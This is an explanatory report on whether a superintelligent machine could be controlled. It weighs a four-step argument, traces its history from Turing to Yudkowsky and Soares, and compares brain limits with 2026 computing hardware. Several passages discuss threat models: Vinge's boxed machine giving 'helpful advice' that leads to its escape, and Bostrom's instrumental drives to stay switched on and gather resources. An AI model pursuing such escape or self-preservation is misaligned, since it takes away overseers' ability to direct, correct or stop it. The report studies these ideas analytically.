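# Would a superintelligent machine be uncontrollable? Brains, computing hardware and the limits of control

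## What is the argument, and what terms does it need?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked since the early 1950s whether anybody could, and whether people would be able to control the result. Those who think they would not often reason in four steps:

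1. Biology bounds the size and speed of human brains.
2. Machines have no comparable bound.
3. Machines can therefore far exceed human intelligence.
4. People cannot reliably control what far exceeds them.

If all four hold, a superintelligent machine would be beyond reliable human control.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about biology and physics, and measurement can settle much of the disagreement over them. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy one body can supply, whereas a company can fill a warehouse with processors and add a second the next year.

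Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. A warehouse of pocket calculators does more arithmetic per second than any person but has no ideas. Step 3 also assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable computer could do it (philosophers call this view computationalism), and that more computation of the right kind yields more intelligence. A sceptic who holds that human intelligence is more than computation can accept steps 1 and 2 but reject step 3, because a computer of any size and speed would still lack the extra ingredient. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle are the best-known defenders of versions of this view. The objection works only if the missing ingredient affects what a machine can do, because a machine that out-planned every general without understanding anything would still raise the problem in step 4.

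Step 4 is separate from the other three because someone can accept that machines will surpass people and still expect people to stay in charge, as a board of directors supervises engineers who know far more than its members do. Rejecting step 3 would not show that machines are safe. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, concluded in September 2026 that present systems already pose behavioural risks and that these risks do not require superintelligence, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

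### Terms

A neuron is a nerve cell, the basic signalling unit of the brain. It signals with a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its axon, the fibre leading to other cells. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where an arriving spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to produce its own spike. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern processor holds billions of them. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values such as 0 and 1. The usual measure of computing power is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications a machine performs each second on numbers with a fractional part.

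The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that far outperforms human minds "in virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban, describes a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, gave a more demanding example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. The difference matters for step 4 because a machine smarter than any one person, unlike one smarter than humanity as a whole, might still be at a disadvantage against governments, companies and armies, in which millions of people work together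 with help from other machines. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* points out.

In this report, control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct and stop a system. A machine that obeys only until it is strong enough to refuse is not under control in this sense. A formal right to overrule the machine is not enough either. According to the Turing Institute, as quoted by NDTV, people have meaningful control only if they can judge the evidence on solid grounds, dispute the options they are given and make a different choice that takes effect. People might lose control without any struggle. *Frontier AI*, a UK government paper on capabilities and risks, distinguishes two ways of losing control. Humans may gradually hand it over to misaligned systems, or future systems may actively reduce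 it.

Alignment is the match between a system's aims and what people want of it. Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through permitted channels, for instance by running it on a computer with no network connection. Control, alignment and containment don't always occur together. A contained system may have terrible aims and still do no harm for as long as the barriers hold. A well-aligned system might run the world kindly while nobody had the power to stop it, which would be alignment without control. Some people would accept that arrangement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected it in November 2026, writing in a post reported by Common Dreams that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

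### Hard, unprovable or impossible

People who call superintelligence "uncontrollable" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most modest claim is that a superintelligence would be hard to control. People might manage it, but only with knowledge, care or time they do not yet have. Failures to control existing systems support this claim, and better control methods would count against it.

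A different claim is that a superintelligence is not provably controllable, meaning that nobody can show in advance, with mathematical certainty, that people will keep control of it. Control may still be possible in practice. No engineer has proved that an airliner will never crash, yet people board airliners without much fear. A missing proof matters more for a superintelligence, though, because there may be no second attempt. Aviation engineers learned partly from crashes, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from the failure.

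The strongest claim is that control is impossible, meaning that no design, institution or future discovery would let people direct, correct and stop a superintelligent machine. A single workable design would refute this claim, including one in which the machine helps its overseers to correct it.

If control is impossible, then it is also hard, and no sound proof of controllability can exist. But control could be hard, or impossible to prove, and still be possible. Some computer scientists have published proofs that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Engineers could still build one particular program that they can certify as safe. Both sides of the debate confuse difficulty with impossibility. Pessimists offer evidence that control is difficult and conclude that it is impossible, while optimists refute the claim of impossibility and carry on as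 if they had also dealt with the difficulty. Yet difficulty alone may be reason enough not to build the machine, if the consequences of failure are bad enough.

Step 4, with its "cannot reliably", falls between the modest claim and the boldest one. It allows that people might keep control by luck.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

Alan Turing stated most parts of this argument in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May, Turing (1951) defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains, which is part of what step 3 needs. He also warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. People might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even then the species should feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks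 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He was gloomier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on a radio discussion programme at about the same time. There he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). Turing did not explain in either passage why the off switch should fail.

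I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before they knew how to keep it that way. Good nevertheless wrote in his opening sentence, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints,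 that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made Good's proviso the main issue. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge also argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one hour for the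 masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that over years of subjective time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

Vinge thought speed was the lesser part of the problem, and called a human-like mind on fast hardware "weak superhumanity". Running a dog's mind at high speed through a thousand years of dog experience might never produce a human insight, and he suspected that a better kind of mind would be as far above people as people are above dogs. He also objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. This reasoning supports only the claim that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control, because competitors can in principle agree on limits, although Vinge doubted that any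 law would hold. He also acknowledged that if Penrose or Searle was right, the singularity, his word for the moment when superhuman intelligence begins to set the pace of change, might never come.

Vinge assumed that a confined machine would want to escape. In 2014, Bostrom gave a reason to expect this. He argued first that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. His second argument was that certain instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal. Machines with very different final goals would therefore tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, some of which would bring them into conflict with anyone who wanted to switch them off.

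Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drew the bleakest conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that engineers do not write down a modern AI system's aims. Engineers adjust billions of numbers through training until the system performs well, but they cannot tell from good performance what it will pursue once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims that nobody chose, and that people would not survive the conflict with it. Their argument is limited to present methods and understanding, and does not establish that control is impossible, although the title might suggest that. They propose a worldwide halt.

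### Who accepts the argument in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's petition has drawn the widest support. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed, by the Future of Life Institute's count, which includes 5,000 signatures from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition. Five Nobel laureates were among the early signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares also supports the petition, though he would have worded it differently. Someone who thinks control is impossible can sign in the expectation that the ban will never end, but signatories need only believe that nobody has yet shown how to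 control a superintelligence.

British institutions have taken a similar line, but more cautiously. The Turing Institute's researchers wrote in their September report of a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge within five years. In the passage NDTV quotes, the five years refers to the arrival of these systems, although NDTV's article opens by saying that humans might lose control within that time. Loss of control could follow if AI systems produce plans that institutions have no adequate means of judging, and move too quickly for organisations to react. Qazinform reported that the researchers also described the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor rather than a proven engineering solution, and asked for work to establish whether people can safely shut deployed systems down. Later in the year the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told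 the prime minister in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is a weaker finding than evidence that the techniques will fail, and in the same letter, quoted in The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said it was still "highly uncertain".

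Individual researchers give numbers, but others tend to repeat them without the conditions attached. Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if there is a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Alex Turner, formerly a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he called the figure an intuitive judgement and said he still regards trustworthy AI as a solvable scientific problem. Wang warned that people may lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are, but said in the same post that he strongly believes a good outcome is possible. All three hold versions of "hard to control", and they want the industry or governments to change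 course because they think doing so could work.

Opponents mostly dispute whether a superintelligent machine is coming. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans", and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects a comprehensive match with human skills to take years, if not decades. Both objections concern the present state of AI and the timing, and are compatible with all four steps of the argument. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further in a post that Common Dreams quotes: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She sees the danger in the people who own the technology. According to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump has called claims about AI risk a "hoax". In September 2026, however, he published an accord in which six American companies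 voluntarily committed to monitor their models and admit outside assessors.

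## What limits the size and speed of a human brain?

Step 1 of the argument is that biology limits the size and speed of human brains. An adult human brain fills about 1,400 cubic centimetres and runs on about 15 watts. Its volume has roughly tripled over the past 2.5 million years, and the main obstacle to tripling again appears to be wiring. As a brain grows, the fibres between its neurons take up room faster than the neurons do, and signals have further to travel.

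### The wiring problem

The cerebral cortex, with the fibres beneath it, makes up about 80% of the human brain. Its outer sheet is grey matter, which holds the cell bodies of neurons and their short local connections. The white matter underneath consists of long axons that link distant regions. Most of these axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that makes spikes travel faster.

In *Evolution of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2014) compared grey and white matter across monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows in proportion to brain volume raised to the power 0.985, and white matter in proportion to brain volume raised to the power 1.241. When brain volume doubles, grey matter therefore grows by a factor of 1.98 and white matter by a factor of 2.36, so white matter takes up a larger share of the brain.

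White matter's share of the brain rises with brain size, from about 22% in a monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres to about 35% in a human brain. Hofman extended the trend to an imaginary primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, 30 times the size of the monkey's. Since 30 raised to the power 1.241 is about 68, this primate should have about 68 times the monkey's 22 cubic centimetres of white matter, or roughly 1,500 cubic centimetres. Hofman's own fit gives 1,470, about half of the brain's volume.

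White matter grows so quickly because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of units. If each of U units had its own fibre to every other unit, the network would need U × (U − 1) fibres. Ten units would need 90 fibres, and twenty would need 380. Large brains don't have room for that many, so each neuron in a larger brain connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Hofman estimates that a human cerebrum has about three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many myelinated axons. Connecting each unit to the same share of the others as in the monkey would have taken about nine times as many axons.

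The shortfall seems tolerable at human size. Each module of cortex connects to about a thousand others, and a signal needs only about two steps on average to get from one module to another. But further growth brings smaller and smaller gains, because once most of a brain consists of connections, the delays that longer fibres impose on all units offset the benefit of adding more. Hofman suggests that large brains divide into more specialised areas for this reason, and that language may sit mainly in one hemisphere because it needs fast local processing.

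Folding helps by keeping connected areas close together. A mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, whereas a human brain has about 2,000. But all the fibres of a fold must pass through the opening at its base, and packing in more folds makes each opening narrower. In one model that Hofman cites, the total area of these openings peaks at a brain size of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex keeps growing but has less room for the fibres that connect it to the rest of the brain.

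Hofman's own estimate of the best size is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present volume. He derives it from the space left for the parts of the brain outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. These parts grow with the brain until it reaches that size. Beyond it, each extra cubic centimetre of brain requires more than one cubic centimetre of extra cortex and wiring, so the other parts have to shrink, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would have no room. Hofman takes the turning point as the size at which processing capacity peaks. He also reports a 1995 model by Cochrane and colleagues, who varied connectivity and axon speed instead. They put the optimum at about twice the present volume and found that human brains already perform within 20–30% of the peak. On those figures, doubling the brain's volume would add only 25–43% more capacity.

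Both estimates extrapolate from one design and are not laws of nature. Nobody has tested a primate with a brain of 3,500 cubic centimetres, and the space left outside the cortex is at best an indirect measure of what a brain can do. Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialised areas might evolve, and claims a limit only within the existing body plan. Some brains built on other plans are far larger than Hofman's optimum. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, gives the weight of a sperm whale's brain as about 10 kilograms. But enlarging a human brain on its present plan would probably soon stop improving what it can do.

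### How fast neurons signal

Longer fibres would matter less if spikes travelled quickly, but a spike's speed depends on how thick its axon is. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) measured axons under an electron microscope in tissue from three human brains and one macaque. In most samples, the myelinated axons averaged less than one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, though a few were much thicker. The thickest human axon found measured 9 micrometres.

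In axons with myelin, conduction speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. Fibres of 10 micrometres in a cat's peripheral nerves conduct at about 50 metres per second, and researchers have recorded up to 27 metres per second in the cortical axons of monkeys. Axons without myelin conduct at less than 1 metre per second. Long fibres in the human brain reach about 15 centimetres. A spike takes 5 milliseconds to cover that distance at 30 metres per second and 150 milliseconds at 1 metre per second. If the cat's ratio of speed to diameter held for very thin fibres too, an ordinary human axon of 0.6 micrometres would conduct at about 3 metres per second, and a spike would take about 50 milliseconds to cover the same distance.

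The fastest axons cross the cortex in 1–5 milliseconds, according to Hofman. This minimum seems to stay about the same across mammals of very different sizes because large brains have a few extra-thick fibres. Thickening all the fibres would not work, because doubling an axon's speed requires doubling its diameter, which quadruples its volume per centimetre. The brain would then swell, so the fibres would have to reach further and be thicker still. Liewald and colleagues cite a calculation that a human brain with the conduction times of a small brain would be impossibly large.

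Slow fibres may also be useful. A neuron that receives signals along fibres with different delays can respond to patterns spread out in time, such as those that distinguish the sounds "b" and "p". Liewald and colleagues suggest that the wider range of delays in large brains may have made new mental abilities possible. This is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to doubt that speeding up every axon and changing nothing else would produce a better mind.

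Neurons are also limited in how often they fire. A cortical neuron typically averages a few spikes per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review by two Caltech biologists of how much information people process. Some neurons can fire much faster. Strong stimuli drive the cells that carry the eye's output to an average of 50 spikes per second, and a single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond.

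The whole cortex cannot fire at such rates because spikes use too much energy. Each spike lets sodium ions into the cell, and molecular pumps then push them out, using one molecule of ATP (the cell's fuel) for every three ions. Karbowski reports that most of the brain's energy goes on pumping ions and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Researchers cited by Hofman used the sizes of axons and the energy available to them to estimate that the cortex can sustain an average of at most 7 ± 2 spikes per second across all its axons. The brain can still do a great deal each second because about 100 billion neurons work in parallel. The low firing rate does more to limit serial speed, the rate at which a brain can take steps that have to follow one another.

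Faster brains may have offered little evolutionary advantage. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026), an essay on brain–computer interfaces, describes the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the body sets the brain's pace. Muscle proteins are broadly similar in all mammals, so commands to muscles have to arrive on similar timescales. Consistent with this, the main brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. If Buzsáki is right, part of the brain's slowness reflects what bodies need, and neurons working without a body might run somewhat faster.

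### Heat, blood supply and the birth canal

Hofman considers three other possible limits on brain size and thinks that none of them is what binds now.

Blood carries away the 15 watts of heat that the brain gives off inside its well-insulated skull, so cooling depends on how fast the blood flows and how cool it is when it arrives. The anthropologist Dean Falk has argued that blood vessels in the head evolved into a kind of radiator, which allowed the human brain to grow as much as it did. A still larger brain would need cooler blood or a faster flow.

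Blood also brings the brain oxygen and glucose. Karbowski notes that a sharp drop in this supply causes loss of consciousness within seconds, and that a complete stop causes irreversible damage within a few minutes. But blood vessels fill only about 4% of the human brain, and Hofman sees no reason why the heart and arteries could not evolve to deliver more blood at higher pressure. He relies on Cochrane and colleagues, whose analysis suggests that heat and metabolism alone would not stop the brain from growing until it reached at least ten times its present size.

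That does not conflict with the energy cap on firing, because a larger brain could have a larger total energy supply while each neuron still received only a little. But the energy has to come from food, and across mammals the brain's energy use rises faster with brain size than the body's does with body size. A big brain might therefore be physically possible but need more energy than an animal could get by finding its own food.

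The birth canal is the best known of the three explanations. It holds that upright walking constrained the shape of the pelvis, so a baby's head now barely fits through it, and that brains stopped evolving to be larger because larger heads killed mothers and infants. Hofman agrees that the pelvis and deaths in childbirth have mattered in human evolution, but doubts that they cap adult brain size. Selection for larger brains in primates has come with single births, longer gaps between them and longer growth after birth. Human infants add white matter very rapidly in their first months. An adult brain could therefore become larger without a radical change in how the brain develops before and around birth.

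He argues from comparisons between species and gives no measurements of pelvises or of deaths in childbirth, so his case weakens the common claim without refuting it. Step 1 does not depend much on who is right. Surgeons already deliver babies by caesarean section, so medicine could overcome a limit set by the pelvis, but no operation can shorten the fibres that a larger brain would need.

### Ten bits per second

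Conduction speeds and firing rates describe the brain's parts. Zheng and Meister estimated that a whole person processes information at about 10 bits per second.

They treat behaviour as a choice among possible actions. What somebody will do in the next second is harder to guess when more actions are possible and when those actions are more evenly likely. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action and the sum runs over all of them. Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits, and 1,024 give 10. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, or about 10 bits.

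Zheng and Meister count only the differences in a person's actions that affect the task. Hitting a key a millisecond later does not change the text, so they treat that variation as noise and subtract it. The remainder is the rate at which a person makes choices that change the result.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, this makes ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so it is tempting to credit each keystroke with five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit on average, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951. The typist's rate is therefore:

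2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters.

Card-memory contests help to answer the objection that slow fingers may hold the typist back, because they separate taking in information from reporting it. A contestant looks through a shuffled deck of 52 cards and has to recall the exact order, starting only five minutes after the deck first appeared. There are 52 × 51 × 50 × ... × 1 possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so a perfectly remembered deck holds about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds, which works out to 17.7 bits per second, less than twice the typist's rate.

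Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
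| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these rates is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The speech figure is probably too high because it counts some of the redundancy in language. The spread doesn't trouble Zheng and Meister, because the gap that interests them is far larger.

That gap is between what people's senses take in and what they do. A cone, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round sensory input to a billion bits per second, 100 million times the 10 bits per second that people express in behaviour.

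The ratio depends on where one measures the inflow, because the retina compresses the image before it leaves the eye. About a million fibres run from each eye to the brain, and at 50 spikes per second and two bits per spike they could carry at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of only about 10 million for the same output. Even the lowest of these figures is a million times the typist's rate.

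Nobody has explained why a person's output is so low, at about 10 bits per second by this measure. A single cortical neuron can transmit about as much. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain needs all its neurons to average out noise, because single neurons are remarkably precise. They also doubt that the brain has too few neurons to go faster. One published model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region heavily involved in planning, has as many neurons as about 5,000 fruit flies.

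People seem unable to think along several lines at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although weighing them all in parallel would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit has an evolutionary origin. The earliest nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from predators, and an animal that can be in only one place needs to make only one decision about where to go next. Human thought may have inherited this limit, but the theory does not identify the brain circuit that imposes it. The figure of 10 bits per second is weaker support for step 1 than the figures on axons, because conduction delays follow from anatomy, whereas the slow rate of behaviour has no agreed cause and may not be a fixed ceiling.

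### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate ignores most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski developed the objection in a published comment. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. The objection therefore narrows the claim to conscious tasks, for which Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight".

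Even within a conscious task, the measure excludes most of the work. Jiang gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The turn requires fine control of grip, joints and muscles, with constant correction by touch and sight, but the measure counts only the choice of which face to turn. Similarly, in conversation, a few words can convey a great deal to somebody who shares the speaker's language, history and surroundings, but the measure counts only what the words add to that shared context.

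It is also unclear whether people think faster than they act. Every estimate in the table comes from people performing a fixed task with their natural bodies, so a faster stream of plans or ideas in the head could go unmeasured. Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister believe that the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion. In their view, people could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake this for having them all at once. They predict that a person with a direct link from brain to computer would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. The implants in their review were too slow to test this, since the fastest decoded speech at 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed.

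Finally, the rate does not depend on how good the choices are. Two chess players who move equally fast produce roughly the same number of bits per second, even if one is a beginner and the other the world champion.

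## How does today's computing hardware compare with a brain?

By one careful estimate, a single 2026 AI chip does more arithmetic per second than a computer would need to match a human brain at every cognitive task. The true requirement may be far higher, and the arithmetic is useless without the right program. Speed comparisons are harder to interpret, because computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but AI models write only tens or hundreds of times faster than people speak.

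### How much computing power would match a brain?

Nobody can measure a brain's computing power directly in FLOP/s, because neurons don't add and multiply numbers as a computer does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can calculate how many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer.

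Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the signals between brain cells. A process inside a neuron affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends, so a model can leave out or simplify everything else. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. The number of spikes arriving at synapses each second is then:

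Low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³

High end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵

In simple models, each signal arriving at a synapse requires about one operation, such as adding the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case synapses do something more complicated. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

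The same estimate also has to cover the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, it comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s each. The upper figure would be enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents that produce a spike, though Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. Learning is a larger uncertainty. He thinks it probably fits within the range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as those carried by local electric fields or non-neuronal cells, to add little, because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

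Carlsmith's personal judgment is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many other estimates do, and lower than the few spikes per second that Zheng and Meister give for a cortical neuron. Changing the rate to 5 spikes per second, and nothing else, would make the range 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁷.

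Other assumptions could raise the estimate much further. The exact timing of spikes may matter more than simple models allow for, or a computer may have to update every synapse continuously rather than only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith also cites a neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. If every neuron needed a network that elaborate, reproducing the whole brain might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

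There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. Evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so more efficient designs may be possible. Carlsmith finds these reasons stronger than the ones for a higher estimate, though he notes that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

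Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses that this job occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing. He calls these guesses "very made-up". Together, these figures give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same method applied to the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the retina's work the program has to reproduce.

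Carlsmith bases the limit method on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It implies that an ideal computer running on the same power as a brain could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Matching a brain could require more than that, because the brain may not work through operations of this kind.

The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the research group AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one message passed along a network. Supercomputers perform a fairly constant number of operations for each message they pass. If brains have the same ratio, which nobody has shown, they perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

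### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as the original would, and it could take far more computing than matching what the brain can do. AI Impacts lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power an emulation would need at three levels of detail. Simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Including the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells would take 10²² FLOP/s, and including their chemistry would take 10²⁵. The last figure is ten billion times Carlsmith's best guess.

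The computing power needed to simulate something is a poor measure of how much computing it does. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts page gives the example of three large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand smaller ones. Simulating them takes a powerful computer, although they do no more useful computing than a Zilog Z80, a processor from the 1970s. A brain emulation has to include chemical detail because nobody knows which details matter to thought, but a designer who knew could leave out the rest.

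### Chips and data centres in 2026

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists its Rubin processor at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, four times Carlsmith's best guess. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but that figure is for less precise 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip some of the work. A rack of 72 Rubin processors reaches 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits, nearly three times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

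Companies combine thousands of racks in a data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of an older NVIDIA chip, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site held the record for computing capacity, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from July, and in November its *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

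| Estimate or machine | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| V100, the chip Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020 | up to 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith's best guess for matching a brain | 10¹⁵ |
| One Rubin processor (16-bit) | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ |
| Rack of 72 Rubin processors (16-bit) | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Emulation as a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Meta's Prometheus site, May 2026 | about 7.6 × 10²⁰ |
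| Amount Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be too little | 10²¹ |
| Emulation with detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² |
| Emulation with cell chemistry | 10²⁵ |

The figures for machines are peaks that real programs rarely reach, and a large site usually divides its chips among many jobs. Even so, the table supports step 2 of the argument as far as total computing power goes. The largest site by electrical capacity is at New Carlisle, where Amazon runs it for Anthropic. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

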